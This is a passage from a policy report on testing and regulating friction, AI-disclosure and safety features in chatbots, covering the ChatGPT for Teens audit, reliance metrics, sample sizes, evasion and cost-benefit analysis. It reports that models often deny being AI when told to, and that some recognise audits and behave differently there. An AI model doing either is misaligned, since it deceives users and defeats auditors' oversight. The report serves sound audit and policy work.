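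The wording of the prompts can affect the result more than the choice of model. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether models disclose that they are AI when users ask. The researchers collected 3,152 questions from 784 people in 49 countries, who typed or spoke what they would say if they were unsure whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the questions were direct, while others were more like "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?" Even when the question was direct, disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. For text, phrasing accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure and the choice of model for 18%. An auditor who used only one phrasing could easily rank the products in the wrong order.

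A firm that builds an app on one of these models can also change the model's behavior with a single hidden instruction. When the researchers told the best-performing models "Never say you are AI", disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% with no role or instruction to less than 5%. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (Diep, 2025), an audit of sixteen models, found that professional roles can suppress disclosure too. Newer models may do better, but a good result for a model is weak evidence about the apps built on it. Over 20 turns of conversation, disclosure rose in some scenarios and fell in others.

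### The ChatGPT for Teens audit

*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested a finished product with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. OpenAI says that teenagers who use ChatGPT for extended periods get more frequent break reminders. Testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages, or about an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of each chat, so a teenager who starts a new chat for every subject might never see one.

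Whether such a timer complies with a three-hour rule depends on how the law defines an interaction. Colorado's August draft lets one interaction span several threads, but the law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's law does not define when one interaction ends and another begins. An auditor could test an unbroken chat, a chat with a long pause and a session split across several chats, but the regulator would have to specify which should trigger a reminder.

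The audit also shows why testers should look for false alarms. Child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. After the launch, ChatGPT provided a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource for 74% of them. It also provided one for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which needed one. The institute worries that teenagers who get too many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

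A feature can also trigger reliably without changing the outcome. In 80 runs, testers asked ChatGPT to do homework assignments with Study mode, its tutoring feature, turned off. A reminder suggesting Study mode appeared in 91% of the runs, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of the assignments. The testers were trying to get answers, so some real students might have accepted the tutoring. Still, an inspector who only counted reminders would have scored the feature at 91%.

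Testers received no parental alerts after explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI disputes the findings, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports its response that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI told the institute that parent and teen accounts must first be linked for about three hours, and later added this to its help pages. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, and the institute stands by its interpretation. The institute's parent organisation receives funding from OpenAI, though that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults. A rule could prevent such disputes by requiring firms to publish how long each feature takes to activate, and auditors to record when they set up each account.

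Auditors also need some test accounts that they have used normally for a long time. The only alerts the institute received came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), which evaluated five companion apps, covered only new users. It argues that a single AI notice is not enough for apps designed around frequent, intimate conversation, but testing new accounts cannot show how people respond after months.

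Products also change between audits. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns requirements of the EU's AI Act into automatic checks, describes an advice chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day and had a manual audit every quarter. The firm rebuilt its collection of source documents without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the share of answers with made-up information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Staff sampled only 50 of the day's answers, which at those rates would contain about two errors before the rise and four after it, too few to detect the change reliably. The firm also edited the chatbot's instructions three times without a compliance review. A rule should therefore require retesting after changes to the source documents, instructions or model.

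### Measuring what users do

A behavioral test needs separate measures of overreliance and underreliance:

Wrong-answer acceptance rate = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

Right-answer acceptance rate = right answers accepted / right answers shown

Firms should report separately how often users accept wrong answers and how often they accept right ones, because a single figure that combines the two rates can mislead. In a hypothetical trial, a warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 50% and of right answers from 95% to 65%. Bo and colleagues' ratio, which divides the right-answer rate by the wrong-answer rate, improves from 1.19 to 1.30. But if the assistant is right 90 times in 100, then for every 100 answers the warning stops users from accepting 3 wrong ones and makes them reject 27 right ones.

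To test a medical warning, researchers could randomly give participants either the normal product or a copy without the warning. Each participant would read descriptions of 25 imaginary patients and decide whether each should wait, see a doctor or call an ambulance. The assistant's advice would be right for 20 patients and wrong for five. Researchers would count advice as accepted if the participant chose what it recommended, which is closer to real use than asking participants to rate whether the advice seems right. Participants should also use the product for a few weeks before the test, because a warning that works at first may stop working within a month.

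The planted errors should be mistakes the product has actually made, shown with whatever warning it displayed at the time. If researchers invent an error and add a warning by hand, they learn whether people heed warnings but not whether the product puts them in the right places. Real errors become harder to collect as assistants improve. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, researchers need about 5,000 questions to find 50 mistakes.

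In their 2025 paper on measuring overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues explain that counting how often people agree with an assistant is not enough, because some would have reached the same answer anyway. Many researchers therefore record each person's own answer first and count how often they switch to the assistant's. But answering first is a form of friction that can reduce overreliance, so it could distort the test. Another option is to add a third group without AI to see how often people make the same mistakes unaided.

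The paper also argues that recording only whether people accept or reject an answer misses much of how they use assistants, such as asking follow-up questions or keeping only parts of an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking reliance over a whole conversation, recording whether people open sources, and measuring outcomes, sometimes days or weeks later. For Winters's question, the outcome would be whether he saw a doctor in time. These measures are more realistic but harder to base a pass mark on. A regulator could base the pass mark on the two acceptance rates, then check whether products that pass also do well on the other measures.

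### How many people a test needs

The size of the test depends mostly on how small an effect it has to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the two groups' acceptance rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of judgments needed in each group is:

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

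Detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60% requires about 82 judgments per group (a numerator of about 3.25 divided by the squared difference, 0.04). Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires about 1,100 per group, because the numerator is still about 2.73 but the squared difference is only 0.0025.

These figures apply only if every judgment comes from a different person. Ten judgments from one person provide less information than one judgment from each of ten people, because a trusting person tends to accept most answers and a skeptical one to reject them. To correct for this, researchers multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is how similar one person's judgments are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five wrong answers per person and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. Each group then needs about 30 people to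 detect the larger effect and about 400 to detect the smaller one.

A test large enough to detect a benefit may be too small to detect a harm. Suppose each group has 30 people, and each person also judges 20 right answers. If the warning cuts acceptance of right answers from 90% to 80%, the test will miss the drop about four times in ten, assuming the same ρ. A regulator should therefore choose the smallest useful benefit and the smallest harmful change it wants to catch, and require enough people to detect both.

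### Evasion by firms and users

Firms can design a feature to pass a test without protecting anyone, and users can avoid a feature that works.

| Form of evasion | How it shows | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging every answer alike | Warnings are as common on right answers as on wrong ones | Outcome metrics, including both acceptance rates |
| Hiding the notice | Users cannot recall it a few minutes later | Unannounced tests on ordinary devices |
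| Tuning to the test prompts | Results get worse when the wording changes | Rotating prompts that firms have not seen |
| Firing only on harmless topics | There are many warnings overall but few on urgent questions | Usage logs broken down by topic and urgency |
| Making the feature irritating | Many users switch it off within weeks | Opt-out rates, and results that include people who opted out |
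| Users moving to tools without it | Use of the product falls, or people use it without logging in | Surveys and volunteer panels that cover several products |

**Hedging every answer** is easy, because it may take only one extra sentence in the model's background instructions. A calibration test alone might miss it, as in the earlier example of a system that labelled every answer "70%". A behavioral test would detect it, because people would accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Milder overuse is harder to judge, since a firm may add too many warnings out of genuine caution. Regulators would not need to prove a motive if they set a limit on false alarms.

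Testers can partly measure whether a firm is **hiding the notice** by checking features such as its size and position, as the cookie-banner audits did. They should also ask participants what the notice said. Unannounced tests keep a firm from improving the display just for the inspection, but test accounts can be easy to recognise because they are often new, send similar messages and connect from the same place. The Youth AI Safety Institute's accounts, for example, connected from the San Francisco Bay Area. Volunteers who record their own screens would be harder for a firm to identify, but their recordings may contain private conversations.

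Auditors can detect **tuning to the test prompts** by comparing a product's results on published prompts with its results on new ones. For example, a warning might appear for 95% of the published prompts but only 60% of equally serious new ones. *RealityTest*'s written questions are public, so firms could train on them. An auditor would need to collect more from real people, because the machine-written questions in that study were much less varied. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) generates legal test questions from judicial opinions and uses them to detect changes in chatbots over time. Courts keep issuing opinions, so an auditor could keep adding new questions. Some current models recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use. New wording may not fix that, so auditors also need to compare the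 results with real conversations.

**Showing warnings only on harmless topics** can leave the total number of warnings unchanged. Between the two rounds of the ChatGPT audit, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline rose from 4% to 58% for substance use but fell from 63% to 3% for depression. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to pass a test, but a single average across topics would have hidden both changes.

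Logs can reveal such patterns in real use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of users' conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how each responds to different kinds of vulnerability. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, while Replika consistently asked questions. A regulator could similarly use logs to measure how often a warning follows a message about urgent symptoms. To protect privacy, the analysis could run on the firm's computers and return only totals. But the firm's software would probably sort the messages by topic, and it could classify urgent questions as routine. An auditor could check for this by having some conversations through ordinary accounts, then seeing how the firm classified them.

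**Making the feature irritating** can lead users to switch it off, and the firm can then say that they chose to. Measuring only the users who kept the feature would overstate its effect. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of wrong answers from 80% to 60%, but 70% of users switch it off and go back to accepting 80%. The average for everyone who started with the warning is 74%, a drop of 6 percentage points instead of 20. A high opt-out rate does not prove that the firm made the feature irritating on purpose, because useful friction annoys people too. A regulator could compare the firm's version with a simple reference design and ask for an explanation if many more users switch off the firm's version and it works no better.

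Friction can also be too easy to switch off. In ChatGPT, parents can set Study Hours, during which a teenager's new chats start in Study mode. The teenager can leave that mode by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message, once per chat. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment. They also got around Quiet Hours, when the app is supposed to be unavailable, by changing the device's time zone. An audit should test the intended use, these workarounds, and others such as padding a prompt to reach a word minimum.

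**Moving to tools without the feature** is the hardest evasion to measure. Consumer Reports notes that children can avoid ChatGPT's parental controls by opening another account or using it without logging in. Firms can try to detect children who use adult accounts, but this may fail. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's audit, accounts registered to 19-year-olds never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13. Adults can choose a competitor or run a downloadable model on their own computer. A firm's logs show that someone has left but not what they use instead. A panel of volunteers who share their activity across several products could help show whether a rule reduces mistakes or whether people just make them on other products, though the volunteers may not be typical users. Applying the rule to all the large providers would give users fewer reasons to switch, but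 it would not affect models they run themselves.

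## Weighing the costs, the benefits and the alternatives

A friction rule can be lawful, well drafted and easy to test and still cost people more than it saves them. Friction pays when the harm it prevents from wrong answers exceeds the value of the right answers people reject plus the time it takes:

errors avoided × cost of an accepted error > right answers lost × value of a right answer + time spent

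The cost of an error includes harm to other people, such as the legal bills that Nippon Life blames on ChatGPT.

### The break-even point

In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Friction cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 60%, and the share of right answers they accept from 95% to 85%. People therefore accept 20 fewer wrong answers but also 90 fewer right ones. Even ignoring the time it takes, friction is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

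The table repeats the calculation for more accurate assistants, with the same acceptance rates. The last column adds time, on the assumption that friction takes ten seconds per answer, or 167 minutes for all 1,000, and that someone who rejects a right answer spends five minutes finding it elsewhere.

| Right answers per 1,000 | Errors avoided | Right answers lost | Break-even ratio, before time | Break-even cost of an error, with time |
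|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 20 | 90 | 4.5 | 31 minutes |
| 960 | 8 | 96 | 12 | 81 minutes |
| 980 | 4 | 98 | 24.5 | 164 minutes |
| 990 | 2 | 99 | 49.5 | 331 minutes |

Missing a blood clot does far more harm than losing 331 minutes, while a disappointing recipe usually does less harm than losing 31 minutes. Cases in between, such as a question about a lease, are harder to judge.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies the same idea to AI at work and calls the result the break-even defect cost. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, so it is worth using only if each extra error wastes less than 600 minutes. This measure suits a regulator, who can publish the break-even figure for a subject without estimating the harm from every possible error.

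Friction on selected answers has a much lower break-even point. Suppose the 98% accurate assistant adds friction to half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, or 59 answers in 1,000. The friction prevents two errors instead of four, but people lose only about five right answers instead of 98. Including the time the friction takes, it breaks even if an error wastes just 17 minutes.

A delay that seems trivial to one person can add up to millions of hours across all users. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. A ten-second delay on each message would have taken users about 6.9 million hours a day. About 330 million of the daily prompts came from the United States, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*, so American users would have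 spent about 917,000 of those hours.

Traffic has probably grown since. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. The worldwide estimate of 6.9 million hours is too high if people spend the ten seconds reading the answer, and too low if the interruption makes them lose their train of thought. Adding friction to only 59 answers in 1,000 would cut the total to about 410,000 hours.

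### How often assistants still make mistakes

Which row of the table applies depends on how often current assistants are wrong, which varies by task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The paper also grouped the prompts into families of four and counted a family as solved only if the model was right consistently, across repeated tries and all four variants. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

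The first figure is more relevant to someone who asks a question once, and the second to someone who relies on an assistant for similar questions every day. The researchers built the test from prompts that at least one model had failed, so neither figure is an everyday error rate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, so someone who photographs a rash may get a wrong answer more often than someone who describes it.

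Checking factual claims still produces more errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access correctly judged 86.4% of statements from a fact-checking database. At the acceptance rates in the example, that gives a break-even ratio of about 3. But 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If the same proportion holds for the rest, accuracy is closer to 95% and the ratio is about 9.

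The study also suggests that human review can make results worse. The researchers had people judge statements with help from an older model, GPT-4o, then used the results to predict how people would do with Sol. They predicted 83.0% accuracy if people decided every case after seeing Sol's assessment, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone. Predicted accuracy was highest, at 86.7%, when people decided only the 13.9% of cases where Sol was least certain. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol as they did to GPT-4o.

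The participants erred mainly by trusting their own information too much. Correcting that bias would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. A prompt to doubt every answer could therefore lead amateurs to replace good advice with their own mistakes. Adding friction only to the few answers where the assistant is unsure carries less of that risk.

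### Whether people stay vigilant

The table uses an assumed 80% acceptance rate for wrong answers, however rare those answers are. People probably become less careful as assistants improve, and sometimes they have good reason to.

In Lijo's model, a worker checks an AI's draft for as long as checking is worth the time. Finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, whatever the AI's accuracy. The worker therefore misses about 8% of the errors if the AI errs in 10% of drafts, and about 42% if it errs in 2%. Missing a larger share is reasonable in the second case because each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors, so friction that forced this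 worker to check more would waste time.

The argument for friction is stronger when people overestimate the AI. In the same model, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not on people. A reviewer with that false belief checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none for a reviewer who knew the true rate. Using a different model, Qi and Wang (2026) similarly found in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that better AI can worsen the joint performance of a person and the AI if the person overrates it, but not if the person judges it accurately.

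An older experiment found something like this in people. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes. According to Innovation Growth Lab, recruiters with the better AI made less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, and the effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment, data labellers missed what they were looking for more often when it was rarer.

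Vigilance may also fade quickly after a warning, such as an obvious AI failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote Python functions with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced hidden errors. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers, and overall people did no better after an obvious failure than before one. When they missed an error, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

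Declining vigilance can raise or lower the break-even point. Suppose an assistant is 98% accurate and people accept 95% of its wrong answers instead of 80%. If friction still cuts acceptance to 60%, it prevents seven errors instead of four, and the ratio falls from 24.5 to 14. If people have also stopped paying attention to the friction, and acceptance falls only to 90%, the friction prevents one error and the ratio rises to 98.

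Where friction is added also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI's suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting took extra effort. An extra step should therefore come before accepting a doubtful answer, and rejecting or correcting it should stay easy.

### Who gains and who loses

Beginners have the most to gain from protection but are the least able to act on a general instruction to check for errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners probably need the relevant evidence, such as a failing example, more than they need a pause.

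**Experts** lose time to steps that give them no new information, and those who use assistants all day lose the most. But in Dell'Acqua's study, it was the experienced recruiters who became less accurate with better AI, so exempting experts could remove friction for people who have stopped checking the AI's output.

The same friction can burden disabled users more than others. If a blind person's screen reader spoke a five-second notice before each of 60 replies, the notices would take five minutes, while a sighted person could ignore them at a glance. Holding down several keys to read a reply, as one of Chen and Gero's designs required, may be impossible for someone with a tremor. Some disabled people also rely on an assistant to read their mail or fill in forms without another person's help, so they lose more when friction drives them away. A rule would need to require an accessible version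 of every step and tests that include disabled people.

Children may not be able to do what the friction requires. ITIF, a US technology-policy think tank, says in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that deductive reasoning and an understanding of long-term consequences generally aren't fully developed until about 15 or 16. A counter-argument that helps an adult may just confuse a ten-year-old. If a child that age asks for a drug dose, an assistant would serve them better by declining to give it and telling them to ask a parent.

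People without access to a professional face higher stakes on both sides of the decision rule. ITIF reports that a shortage of mental-health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. Many of them would get no answer without an assistant, so losing a right answer does them more harm. A wrong answer also does more harm, because no professional will correct it later. "Ask your doctor" doesn't help someone who has no doctor. A free nurse line or a page from a public health service would be more useful.

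### Alternatives to a mandate

Each alternative below could reduce the harm from wrong answers, so the same three quantities apply: errors avoided, right answers lost and time spent.

| Option | How it could prevent harm | Right answers lost | Users' time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Firms that pay for damage have a reason to prevent it | Possibly many, if firms refuse risky questions | None | Victims must notice the error and prove it hurt them |
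| Published reliance tests | Buyers can compare products, and firms want better results | None directly | None | Firms can ignore poor results |
| Duties on professionals | A trained person checks before anyone relies on the answer | Few | Professionals' time only | Misses people who ask an assistant directly |
| Public procurement | Public bodies buy only products that pass a test | Depends on the test | Depends on the product | Covers only some users |
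| Optional modes | People who want checks can have them | Few | Volunteers' time only | Those most at risk may not opt in |
| Age-specific rules | Children get stronger protection | Some, if firms mistake adults for children | Children's time, plus any age checks | Leaves out most adults |
| Leaving it to firms | Firms improve accuracy and choose their own features | None required | None required | Firms don't bear all the harm |

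**Liability** lets firms choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that employees who check AI work will check the right amount if their expected penalty equals the damage their errors cause. The same logic could apply to the makers of assistants. If an error does $1,000 of harm but victims can prove only one case in four, the firm would have to pay $4,000 in each proven case. A firm facing penalties that large might stop its assistant from answering medical questions, and people would lose many correct answers. ITIF similarly objects to vague duties of care, which it expects to produce frivolous lawsuits and excessive restrictions.

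New York's proposed S7263 is a narrower version that would make firms liable for damage caused by chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, including those in health and law. It would help someone misled by a chatbot posing as a doctor, but it might not help Scott Winters, the pastor with the blood clot, unless a court decided that giving medical advice amounts to impersonating a doctor.

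**Published reliance tests** take no time from ordinary users and provide the acceptance rates needed for the decision rule. Few patients will read the results, but hospitals, insurers and journalists might. A regulator could also drop a planned mandate for a subject if the results show that the break-even cost is too high.

**Duties on professionals** assign the checking to people who know how to do it, but their employers have to give them an incentive to do it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, keeping people checking becomes ever more expensive as AI improves, because nearly all the work is right whether they check it or not. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding the checking itself reduces harmful delegation, though the effect varies with workers' ability. An employer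 could reward checking by planting known errors and paying staff to find them, which would also make errors more common.

A public body can use procurement to require a feature without imposing it on everyone. For example, a school district buying an assistant for 100,000 students could ask bidders for test results showing how much users rely on the assistant, and reject any product if users accepted too many of its wrong answers. Other customers would benefit if the firm sold them the same version.

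**Optional modes** respect people's preferences, but many people prefer convenience. ITIF points out that when Meta let Facebook and Instagram users switch to chronological feeds in 2023, many still preferred the personalised one. ITIF takes this as evidence that policymakers should respect what users want. It also suggests that few people would turn on friction they don't already value.

The dispute over age-specific rules shows where supporters and opponents of mandates differ. ITIF opposes mandatory warnings, break reminders and time limits, which it thinks children will ignore or avoid by opening new accounts. It prefers parental controls and a "child flag" that parents set once on a device, so that apps can identify underage users without checking everyone's age. Oduro, of Data & Society, shares ITIF's doubts about notices that a chatbot isn't human, and both support crisis referrals.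 But Oduro wants limits on manipulative design for users of all ages, because her organisation's research found that chatbots can escalate distress in adults too. She also wants independent audits, a duty on firms to report missed crises and false alarms to the state attorney general or another responsible agency, and a way for users to have a person review serious complaints.

ITIF does accept outside standards for some products. It praises a Utah law on mental-health chatbots that involves licensed therapists in development and calls for testing to ensure the chatbots pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This is close to a performance standard that compares the product with the help it replaces. A similar standard for medical questions would have to account for people who have no doctor.

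**Leaving it to firms** looks best when they are improving their models quickly. With the 96% accurate assistant in the example, people accept 32 errors per 1,000 answers. Friction cuts that to 24 but loses 96 right answers, while raising accuracy to 98% cuts it to 16 without losing any. Even if people then became less careful and accepted 95% of the remaining errors, they would accept 19. But a better average can hide poor accuracy on one subject, as it does for photographs in Kelly and colleagues' test. A firm has less reason to fix such a weakness if few customers use the assistant for that subject, or if the people harmed by the mistakes are not its customers.
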